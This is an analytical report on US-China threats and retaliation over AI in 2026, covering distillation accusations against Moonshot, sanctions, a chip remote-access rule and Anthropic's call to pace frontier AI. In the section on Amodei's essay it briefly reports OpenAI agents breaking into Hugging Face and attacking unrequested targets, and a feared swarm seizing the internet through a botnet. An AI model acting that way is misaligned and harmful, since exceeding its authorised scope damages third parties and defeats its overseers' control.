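| Condition | Chinese firms carry out covert, industrial-scale distillation that crosses the line into theft | An action causes "substantive harm" to Chinese interests |
| Tools named | Sanctions and the Entity List | None |
| Left open | Where distillation becomes theft, which firms would suffer, when, and whether Washington would act at all | What counts as substantive harm, and the form, timing and target of any response |

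Bessent was fairly clear about the penalty but vague about the offence, which is less useful for securing compliance than the reverse. American officials say they distinguish legitimate distillation from theft, but Bessent did not say how many questions or accounts would make it theft.

Kratsios had already accused Moonshot of the conduct that Bessent described, so by the White House's account the condition for punishment had been met and Washington only had to decide whether to act. Saying that punishment was "on the table" committed Washington only to considering it. Bessent did not say that Moonshot could escape punishment by stopping. Moonshot could not undo the alleged offence, because the model was finished and people around the world had already downloaded it.

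MOFCOM made its response depend on American actions, so further accusations alone would not trigger it. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would almost certainly have counted as substantive harm. A ban on federal purchases of Chinese models might not have counted, since the Chinese companies would have lost little.

American officials could learn little from the phrase "all necessary measures". MOFCOM used it the same day in a separate statement about a new 12.5 per cent American tariff, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). In March 2025, the Commerce Department had added 80 organisations from China and other countries to the Entity List, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. MOFCOM promised "necessary measures" then too, according to Global Times' *Ministries criticize US blacklisting of Chinese entities*, but the tariff war broke out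 a week later, so any response to the listings is hard to separate from it.

In its July statement, MOFCOM also accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though the account in Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) names none of them. MOFCOM cited nearly 200 American startups that wanted to keep using Chinese models, and urged Washington to listen to them and strengthen talks on AI.

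Beijing was considering retaliating by restricting foreign users' access to Chinese models, according to Reuters' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. A restriction would affect later models and online services, but not the copies of K3 already in use. It would also hurt the American startups that were lobbying against sanctions and send their business to OpenAI and Anthropic.

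### The opposition in America

The startups MOFCOM mentioned had written to the administration on 22 July, the day of Bessent's threat. In their letter, the 179 signatories called denying them foreign models "a tax on intelligence". David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House and still had influence with Trump, wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump under pressure from all sides*.

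Larger companies were divided. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account based on more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, spent weeks debating what to do about Chinese open-weight models. Their options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed the restrictions. Huang published his first post on X to defend open models. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and Anthropic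 declined to comment.

A government can benefit from threatening sanctions even if it never imposes them. A source close to the administration told Axios that it was pursuing something "slower and more durable" than a ban, including procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports this alongside a prediction by Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, that officials would create just enough legal risk to make regulated businesses avoid the models. A bank choosing a model would have to consider that dealing with the model's developer might become illegal within a year.

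If that was the plan, the threat was aimed at Moonshot's customers as much as at Moonshot, and it helped that Bessent did not say where distillation became theft. A clear threshold would have told American customers which Chinese models were safe to buy. But Ball works for one of Moonshot's competitors and was only predicting a policy. There is also little sign that customers in general are abandoning Chinese models. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that in the week to 6 September, usage of Chinese models on OpenRouter exceeded that of American models for the nineteenth week in a row. That figure covers developers worldwide, however, and could hide a fall among American banks and insurers.

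### The September advisory

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the FBI and two other American security agencies widened the accusation from Moonshot to six companies, adding DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk, the agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in millions of interactions with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). That would make the dispute more than a commercial one, though it would not show that the government had ordered the distillation.

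SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) called the advisory the government's most detailed public account so far. Chen and Li, writing in Global Times, said it provided no evidence. Both descriptions are defensible, because a detailed account can still be impossible for outsiders to check. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is harder to accept from these figures alone. Developers pretrain large models on trillions of tokens, so billions would be a small share. But a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a lot in post-training, and Z.AI's reported delay suggests that it did.

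The agencies recommended defences to American companies and imposed no penalties. If the report about Z.AI is right, those defences have done more to slow distillation than Bessent's threat has. A developer can block suspicious accounts whether or not anyone in Beijing believes that Washington will act.

MOFCOM's reply on 9 September was more precise than its July statement. The ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies "under the pretext of countering distillation". It still did not specify the countermeasures, but American officials now had a better idea of what Beijing would regard as substantive harm. Sanctions on Moonshot for copying Claude would clearly qualify.

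The new wording also did not cover US action against a Chinese AI company on other grounds, such as data security or the theft of chip designs. Washington could take such action and truthfully say that it had nothing to do with distillation. MOFCOM could call the stated grounds a pretext, but it would first have to make that case.

### October's penalties

Washington announced two measures on 19 October, and neither cited distillation. The State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. The Department of Homeland Security made public an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies.

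Charges brought in 2024 alleged that Ding had secretly worked with two companies in China while employed at Google. He founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023 and, the State Department said, claimed it could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

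The sanctions covered Zhisuan, the startup programme MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. According to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026), Washington used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a 2022 law that allows sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. The Treasury's entry for one of the MiraclePlus funds, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the fund's property under American jurisdiction and forbids all transactions with it except imports of goods.

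None of the five was among the companies named in the September advisory. The case against them was also easier to make, because a jury had convicted Ding of taking secrets from Google. Moonshot is accused of collecting answers that Anthropic's model gives to its users, and those answers are less obviously secrets. The October sanctions show that Washington was willing to punish Chinese AI companies for theft, but Moonshot can infer little from them about whether Washington would treat distillation the same way.

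MOFCOM described the second measure as an order to stop using AI from Chinese companies in general. The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, though it also covers other firms' products built on DeepSeek's models, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Homeland Security cited the storage of users' data in China, the Chinese government's power to obtain it, and security flaws in DeepSeek's phone app. Agencies could request exceptions, and the order does not apply to national security systems, as ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports. The order probably did little commercial damage, because the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already restricted DeepSeek.

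The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, signed the order on 24 July, two days after Bessent's threat and three days before MOFCOM's. The department published it almost three months later, after Xi had visited Washington. Someone may have held it back to avoid embarrassing the two leaders, or the paperwork may have taken that long.

MOFCOM answered both measures on 20 October. It told Washington to revoke its restrictions on Chinese AI companies and promised "all necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In a separate statement about the five sanctioned entities, it demanded a correction and said it would otherwise act. Global Times' *China urges US to lift sanctions on five Chinese firms* translates the action as "necessary countermeasures", while Associated Press has "necessary measures". The Foreign Ministry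 was milder when Reuters asked about DeepSeek. It said it would safeguard the rights of Chinese companies, and spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to politicising technology, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

MOFCOM had moved from deterrence to compellence, since it was now demanding that Washington reverse measures already in force. It set no deadline and did not repeat September's threat of "resolute countermeasures". This is consistent with the narrower condition it had attached to that threat, because neither American measure rested on distillation. It also asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' new dialogue on AI. AFP's *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) reports that they had agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

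### Who ended up on a list

Washington does not appear to have put Moonshot on the Entity List or imposed financial sanctions on it by early December. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the list, its first additions since October 2025, but all were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand and linked to the cloud company Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). VOA discussed Moonshot's difficulties at length on 3 December, including limits on its computing power and American defences against distillation, but did not mention a listing.

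Alibaba and Z.AI, two of the other accused companies, are already connected to the list. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, was one of the seven additions in November. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the case concerned the suspected diversion of chips to China and that Alibaba called the listing a mistake. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, when the Commerce Department accused the company, then better known as Zhipu, of helping to modernise China's military. It has kept releasing competitive models, including GLM-5.4 in November, and has worked with Huawei to run its models on Chinese chips. A listing would therefore be a serious problem for Moonshot but perhaps not a fatal one.

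China does not appear to have retaliated over distillation either. Its package of 5 August was a response to other American measures. MOFCOM's September threat has not been tested, because Washington has not penalised anyone on that ground. The lack of action on the July threat is harder to excuse. MOFCOM said in October that the DeepSeek order "severely harms" Chinese companies, which sounds very much like the substantive harm it had warned about, yet no countermeasure had followed by early December.

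### Why Washington held back

American officials had good reason to expect retaliation if they listed Moonshot. In June China had penalized 56 American companies in response to the Pentagon's listing of Alibaba and Baidu, even though that listing did little direct damage. That month, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that in 2025 a committee of several departments had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List, but Commerce had not published their names. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions, according to people familiar with the matter.

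Deterrence probably played a part in Washington's caution, but MOFCOM's threat of 27 July cannot have caused it, because the caution began about nine months earlier. China's rare earth controls of 2025 are a more likely cause. The July threat also did not make Washington more careful in general, since the American telecoms regulator banned new Chinese robots and power inverters the next day.

The case for calling the deterrence mutual is weak. Bessent wanted to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, but there is little evidence that his threat did. Beijing may have refrained from retaliating over distillation simply because Washington had taken no action to retaliate against.

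Bessent's threat could also have been a bluff. He risked nothing by posting it, and the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, keeps the Entity List. Lutnick, who runs Commerce, favoured a less restrictive chip policy than Bessent did, and in November Bessent pointedly said on television that Commerce "has the pen". But the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent had pressed for months for tougher action on chips, and got it that month with a new rule on overseas data centres. He seems to have wanted penalties but lacked the power to order all of them. Because he did not control the list, officials in Beijing would have found it hard to tell a sincere threat of a listing from a bluff.

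The case for calling MOFCOM's October statement a bluff is stronger. In the cases from December 2024 to August 2026 in which China retaliated, it did so within two weeks. More than six weeks after the October measures, it had announced nothing in response. But the measures did little harm to Chinese companies, and the two presidents were due to meet again in November, so Beijing may have decided the measures weren't worth a quarrel.

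The diplomatic calendar also explains much of what Washington did. Industry officials told the New York Times in the summer that they expected no hard measures before Xi's visit in September. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group warned in July that Chinese retaliation could wreck both the visit and the planned talks on AI, depending on how many companies Washington punished and how. Trump avoided confronting Xi over AI at their meetings in Beijing and Washington, according to the Los Angeles Times. In November, when he was asked about the split among his advisers, he described one view as "you don't want to insult China" and declined to say which side was right.

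The wish to protect the summits is hard to separate from deterrence, since the summits partly protected the supply of rare earths. It also does not fully explain why Washington did not list Moonshot. Washington issued its chip rule just before Trump left for the November meeting in Shenzhen and reopened the Entity List days after the meeting, but still left Moonshot off. By then American companies had made clear how much they wanted cheap Chinese models, and a listing could not have removed K3 from their computers. The chip rule may also have made a listing less urgent. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot relies heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. Washington could therefore slow Moonshot's next model without having to prove that the company had used distillation to build K3.

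## The chip rule of November 2026 and the retaliation that was held back

On 16 November 2026 Washington released a chip rule that could slow Moonshot's next model. The next day China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists". The rule took effect two days later. By 5 December China had announced nothing that it described as a response. It had even extended its suspension of the 2024 minerals ban, which would otherwise have resumed automatically.

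### What the rule requires

American export controls already kept Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, but they could still rent them. Operators filled data centres in South-East Asia with the chips and sold Chinese developers computing time over the internet. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

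The new rule restricts the renting of computing power by controlling the chips. A seller needs a Commerce Department licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds together the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them. It exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and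 social networks.

The obligation continues after the sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre later starts serving a large Chinese customer, its operator needs authorisation for the chips it already has. Sellers must also keep records of how their foreign customers check who owns the companies renting the chips.

A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers will divert chips. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of the five countries, whoever will use them, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction.

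Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those without one "face future export restrictions", but Commerce has not said which restrictions or for how long. It has also warned that it could respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions and Entity List designations. These American threats are open-ended too, but the rule gives data centre operators a specific threshold and deadline, which Bessent did not give Moonshot in July.

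Washington's legal authority is open to dispute. Commerce previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it supported a bill that would have extended its powers. It now says its rules have prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) sets out the earlier advice and treats the rule as a significant change of policy.

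Commerce also distanced itself from its own rule. The announcement by its export control bureau, BIS (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue it. Days earlier, Jensen Huang, the chip industry's best-known opponent of controls on China, had resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal over an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls unsubstantiated.

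### Countermeasures and necessary measures

Two Chinese ministries responded on 17 November. MOFCOM expressed strong dissatisfaction, accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, and asked it to return to "consultation and cooperation". It said China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way". The quoted English is from Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, words the condition as "If the US persists".

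Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry was harsher about the rule, calling it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", but milder about the response, promising "necessary measures", Global Times reported. UDN quotes the two ministries using different Chinese terms as well, so the difference does not come from translation. "Necessary measures" could include almost anything, such as more funding for Chinese chipmakers, whereas a countermeasure has to be directed at the United States.

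Guo attached no condition, so on a literal reading he committed China more firmly to act, whatever Washington did next. But Beijing decides what is necessary, and could decide that nothing was. MOFCOM had less freedom to choose the kind of response, but more freedom to decide whether to respond at all.

### What it means to persist

MOFCOM's Chinese text states the condition for retaliation with the idiom *yiyi guxing*, which means stubbornly following one's own course against advice and describes an attitude more than an act. Bloomberg paraphrased the condition as Washington proceeding with the curbs, which suggests that Washington still had time to stop. It had two days before the rule took effect on 19 November. Until then, the threat could in principle deter Washington from going ahead. After that, it could only compel Washington to withdraw or soften the rule, and MOFCOM had set no deadline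 for doing so.

Once the rule was in force, "persists" had several possible meanings.

| What Washington would have to do to "persist" | Had it done so by 5 December? |
|---|---|
| Let the rule take effect | Yes, on 19 November |
| Keep the rule in force | Yes, every day since then |
| Add further restrictions on Chinese companies | Yes, on 23 November |
| Penalise existing data centres that have no licence | No, they have until 17 February |
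| Refuse to discuss the dispute | No, the presidents met on 19 November and planned to meet again in December |

MOFCOM has not said which of these it meant. China has failed to do what it promised if the ministry meant the first, but not if it meant the last, because Washington has not yet given it cause to act. The ministry can therefore let the threat lapse without anyone being able to say when it broke its word. It can also revive the threat in February if Commerce starts refusing licences.

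This freedom weakens the threat because an American official who wanted to avoid retaliation could not tell whether Beijing required repeal of the rule, generous licensing or just another round of talks. The official would naturally choose the smallest concession, which was to hold talks that were already scheduled.

The ministry's August threat, as Global Times reported it, was clearer, because any new American restriction would trigger it. The remote-access rule plainly qualified, and so did the October sanctions on five Chinese entities. The condition has therefore been met at least twice, but China has not visibly carried out the threat.

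### Shenzhen and the Megaspeed listings

On 19 November, the day the rule took effect, Xi received Trump at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen. He had met Trump at the airport the evening before, breaking nearly five decades of precedent, according to a report on NDTV. Xi said that disagreements the two sides could not resolve at once "should be managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating". The report described this as a veiled reference to the American measures. Xi's remark is hard to reconcile with the threat of prompt countermeasures, and he outranks the ministry that made the threat.

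The summit produced little on trade. The two governments had negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of each other's imports, but the first accounts of the meeting gave no date for them to begin. Trump seemed keen to keep the most advanced chips from China while letting American companies go on selling less advanced ones. Washington had already begun in January to consider licences for one of the less advanced chips, Nvidia's H200, case by case, as BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records. But China had since in effect blocked imports of the H200 to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had little reason to want more such sales. According to the Chinese account, there would also be more cooperation on AI.

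Four days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, five of its affiliates and Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, on the Entity List. This may be the first listing of any Alibaba unit, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or would become involved in smuggling chips. Corporate records described in The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* show that Apex had provided Megaspeed with millions of dollars and that one Megaspeed affiliate had pledged computing equipment to Apex as security in 2024. These links establish a business relationship but not smuggling. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

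The listings were probably not Washington's answer to MOFCOM's threat. The investigation began in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). After the scandal at Nvidia, Congress had also pressed Commerce to show that it was enforcing its rules. At most, officials may have waited until Trump had left China. The listings still matter for judging the threat, because Washington penalised part of one of China's largest technology companies less than a week after MOFCOM had warned it not to persist.

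### Two more months without the minerals ban

The suspension of the 2024 minerals ban was due to end on 27 November. The summit report on NDTV had called that date a test of China's resolve. On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027, after an initial suspension of a year.

The short extension can look like a measured signal. China avoided retaliating, kept the ban ready for use and made sure Washington would have to think about it again within weeks. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under MOFCOM, called the decision a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", a friendlier interpretation that could also be true.

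The end date of the minerals suspension looks more like the result of a routine extension than a deliberate signal. Other parts of the truce, including the pause on China's October 2025 rare earth controls, run until 10 January, and Bonnie Glaser told VOA that the minerals extension "approximately aligns" with that date. VOA also reports that MOFCOM had extended other suspensions by two months earlier in November, as they were about to expire. If those now end on 10 January, they were due to lapse around 10 November, before Washington released the chip rule. MOFCOM seems to have given the minerals suspension the same two months, counted from its own expiry date, which would explain why it outlasts the rest of the truce by 17 days. A government that wanted the ban available as soon as the truce ended would have chosen 10 January.

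So the length of the extension probably had nothing to do with the chip rule, but the decision to extend at all is more informative. MOFCOM could have retaliated by letting the suspension run out, without drafting an order or accusing anyone. Instead it extended the suspension a week after its own threat and a day after the Entity List additions. The timing may have been partly due to Trump, who had helped to secure Huang's return to Nvidia hours earlier, according to The Straits Times.

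The extension also preserves China's leverage, whatever MOFCOM intended. The truce expires on 10 January, public comment on the chip rule closes on 19 January, the minerals suspension ends on 27 January, and data centres need their licences by 17 February. Beijing must therefore decide about the minerals three weeks before the licence deadline, by which time it should know more about how strictly Commerce plans to apply the rule. But the leverage may be smaller than in 2024. The US Geological Survey estimates that China mined 36 per cent of the world's antimony in 2025, down from 48 per cent two years earlier, although it still produced nearly all the primary gallium.

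### Why Beijing held back

China had good reason to think retaliation would work. In October 2025, three weeks before the Busan meeting, it answered the ownership rule with sweeping rare earth controls, and Washington suspended the rule. The remote-access rule was also a new technology control issued close to a summit, but this time China chose not to respond as it had a year earlier.

Several analysts think Beijing was protecting its relationship with Trump. "Trump is Xi's best option", Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, said in the syndicated report that NDTV carried. She believed Chinese officials understood that the latest curbs resulted from divisions within the administration, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president and work with the friendlier members of his team. William Yang of the International Crisis Group pointed to the new Congress,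 which takes office in January. Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls, so both presidents want good personal ties before then.

Some Chinese scholars also saw a divided Washington. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Global Times that the rule was hasty and that domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" had driven it. If Chinese officials agreed, they could expect that retaliating would strengthen the faction that wrote the rule and that waiting would give its opponents time to weaken it. Huang's reinstatement would have encouraged them. But Bessent, who pushed the rule through, also handles much of the trade relationship with Beijing and sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, so China can't simply bypass him and deal with the president.

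The risk of ending the truce is a stronger reason for restraint, at least for rare earths. Garcia Herrero expected new controls on them to end the agreement, and with it the lower tariffs that Chinese exporters have had since Busan. But this explains only why China did not use its most powerful tool. The truce survived China's smaller retaliatory measures in June and August, so China could have added a few American companies to a list in November too.

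The rule itself may also have given Beijing reasons to wait. The ownership rule had cut off thousands of companies almost at once, whereas the new rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences, and nobody yet knows how many Commerce will grant. The large Chinese technology companies are believed to hold big stocks of Nvidia chips. Beijing also wants its developers to use Chinese chips, as its treatment of the H200 shows, and the rule encourages this by making American chips harder to rent. Smaller developers such as Moonshot would suffer much more, but Beijing may not consider their difficulties urgent enough to risk the truce.

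### Retaliation or coincidence

On 25 November Washington added to the pressure by announcing plans for tariffs on major trading partners that it accused of having excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of 20 per cent for China. MOFCOM's spokesman, He Yadong, said the next day that China "reserves the right to take necessary measures", VOA reported. This wording is weaker than a promise of countermeasures, though Washington had only announced a plan.

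On 30 November three American agencies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. They said six Chinese decrees issued since April could expose companies and their staff to asset seizures, criminal charges and travel bans. The advisory imposed no sanctions, and a State Department official denied that its timing was related to the presidents' meetings, according to Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* (2026). China's commerce ministry told Washington to stop its "malicious smearing", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The report mentions no threat of countermeasures.

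China introduced two restrictions of its own in the same two days. The first to take effect, on 1 December, tightened the rules on investment abroad. Chinese companies must now report foreign investments at least 10 working days in advance so that officials can review the risks, including those to national security. The rules apply to Chinese investors in every country and came from the economic planning agency, which does not handle trade retaliation. Apart from the date, there is no good reason to connect them with the chip rule.

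The other restriction is harder to classify. On 30 November MOFCOM announced that from 29 December exporters would need licences for certain legged robots and for their joints, software and technology. The announcement came exactly two weeks after Washington released the chip rule, the same interval as between the Pentagon's June listings and China's reply. Chinese companies made 97 per cent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), so the licences could give Beijing leverage. American robot makers rely on Chinese parts. Ukraine's 24 Kanal cited a Morgan Stanley calculation that actuators, which move a robot's limbs, cost about $22,000 per humanoid from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and $58,000 from others. It also raised the possibility that China was responding to the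 chip rule.

MOFCOM gave no hint of that. It justified the controls by citing the robots' military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and said it had notified countries it regularly talks to about export controls, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The order sets limits as detailed as a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour and a jump of 60 centimetres, and officials probably did not work these out in a fortnight. It also applies to buyers in every country and could hurt Chinese companies first. Unitree earns more than 40 per cent of its revenue abroad, and its shares fell 8 per cent, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

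The robot controls could still have been retaliation. The rare earth licences of April 2025 also applied to every country, and MOFCOM announced them two days after Trump's tariffs. *Just Do It* found that China usually imposes sanctions without admitting it. But if the robot controls were a response to the United States, Washington's restrictions on robots are a likelier cause than its chip rule. Bloomberg described China's controls as "tit-for-tat" for the July ban on new Chinese models, and on 28 October Trump had declared imports of industrial robots a threat to national security. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought China was "systematically identifying and controlling" technologies in which its companies play a key role.

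MOFCOM had most probably been preparing the robot controls for some time, and perhaps timed their publication to fall two weeks before Xi was due to meet Trump in Miami. The controls give China more to bargain with there. But they do little to carry out the threat of 17 November, because Washington cannot tell from them that it has been punished for the chip rule, or that repealing the rule would get the controls eased.

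China can respond more directly through Decree 835, one of the decrees that the American advisory complained about. Issued in April, it lets Chinese authorities act against companies and people who help carry out foreign measures, including export controls, that Beijing considers an improper use of legal power. A Malaysian data centre that drops its Chinese customers to keep receiving Nvidia chips would be doing roughly that. Beijing has already used the decree to stop Chinese organisations from helping with two European Union investigations. It does not appear to have used it against a data centre, and few operators will have to choose between the two governments before the licensing deadline in February.

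## Offers to slow down, and how Beijing read them

Governments and companies can also try to calm a rival, which theorists call reassurance. As with threats, those who don't mean it can often offer reassurance as easily as those who do. The best test of such an offer is how much an insincere party would lose by making it. In September 2026 an American company made the most prominent offer to slow frontier AI, while also asking for continued restrictions on China.

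### A slowdown that keeps the lead

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

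Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders would confirm they had. It did not mean halting training. Companies would first give independent evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

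He also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protect models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wrote that a Chinese lead would put the United States and the world in "grave danger", but accepted that pacing AI development worldwide would need China's cooperation.

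Amodei argued for combining the two because, in his view, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. A seven-month lead would let American companies spend up to seven extra months on safety before an unrestrained Chinese developer caught up, and chip controls that widened the lead to a year would let them spend up to a year. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Amodei as wanting the lead to be "as large as possible" to give companies "breathing room". He thought a global agreement on the pace of development was unlikely, so he had reason not to make American caution depend on one.

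This is coherent advice for Washington, but it offers Beijing very little. If China slowed its developers too, American companies would still be ahead and the chip controls would still be in force. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), described the aim as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to stay in place even if China cooperates. Lizzi Lee described the difficulty as Beijing might see it: if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

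For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian of the policy institute GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it felt able to slow down, and nobody seemed to have a clear answer. Qian attributes this more to anxiety about losing to China than to any measurement of Chinese models. If Qian is right, a wider lead would bring demands for a still wider one, and Chinese officials could expect the controls to outlast any slowdown.

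In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Washington would give up the throttling in exchange for pacing, so Beijing could see what it would gain by agreeing.

### The Chinese replies

The Foreign Ministry responded fairly mildly. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also said all parties should work together on AI. He made no threats, which makes sense because a company's essay had not restricted anyone.

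*Global Times* had been much harsher the day before. Its editorial conceded that the essay appeared to be about global security, but called it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and accused Amodei of wanting to shut China out of the global governance of AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the editorial's best-known phrase, "Cold War playbook", to Xi Jinping, but the Associated Press report on ABC News attributes it to the newspaper. The attribution matters because a tabloid editorial did not commit the government to anything, while the same phrase from Xi would have been a rejection by China's leader less than two weeks before he visited Washington.

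The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei soon after he published, which lent some plausibility to *China Daily*'s charge of a "coordinated play". Agreement among competitors could mean that they had seen the same danger, but to a suspicious reader in Beijing it could also look like an arrangement between companies that all compete with Chinese developers.

A company that cared only about holding back Chinese competitors would have given up very little by publishing the essay. Chip controls and action against distillation would help Anthropic's business, and the call for a general slowdown bound nobody until others agreed to it. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's share sale. Chinese officials therefore could not tell from the essay whether Amodei was sincere, though none of this shows that he wasn't.

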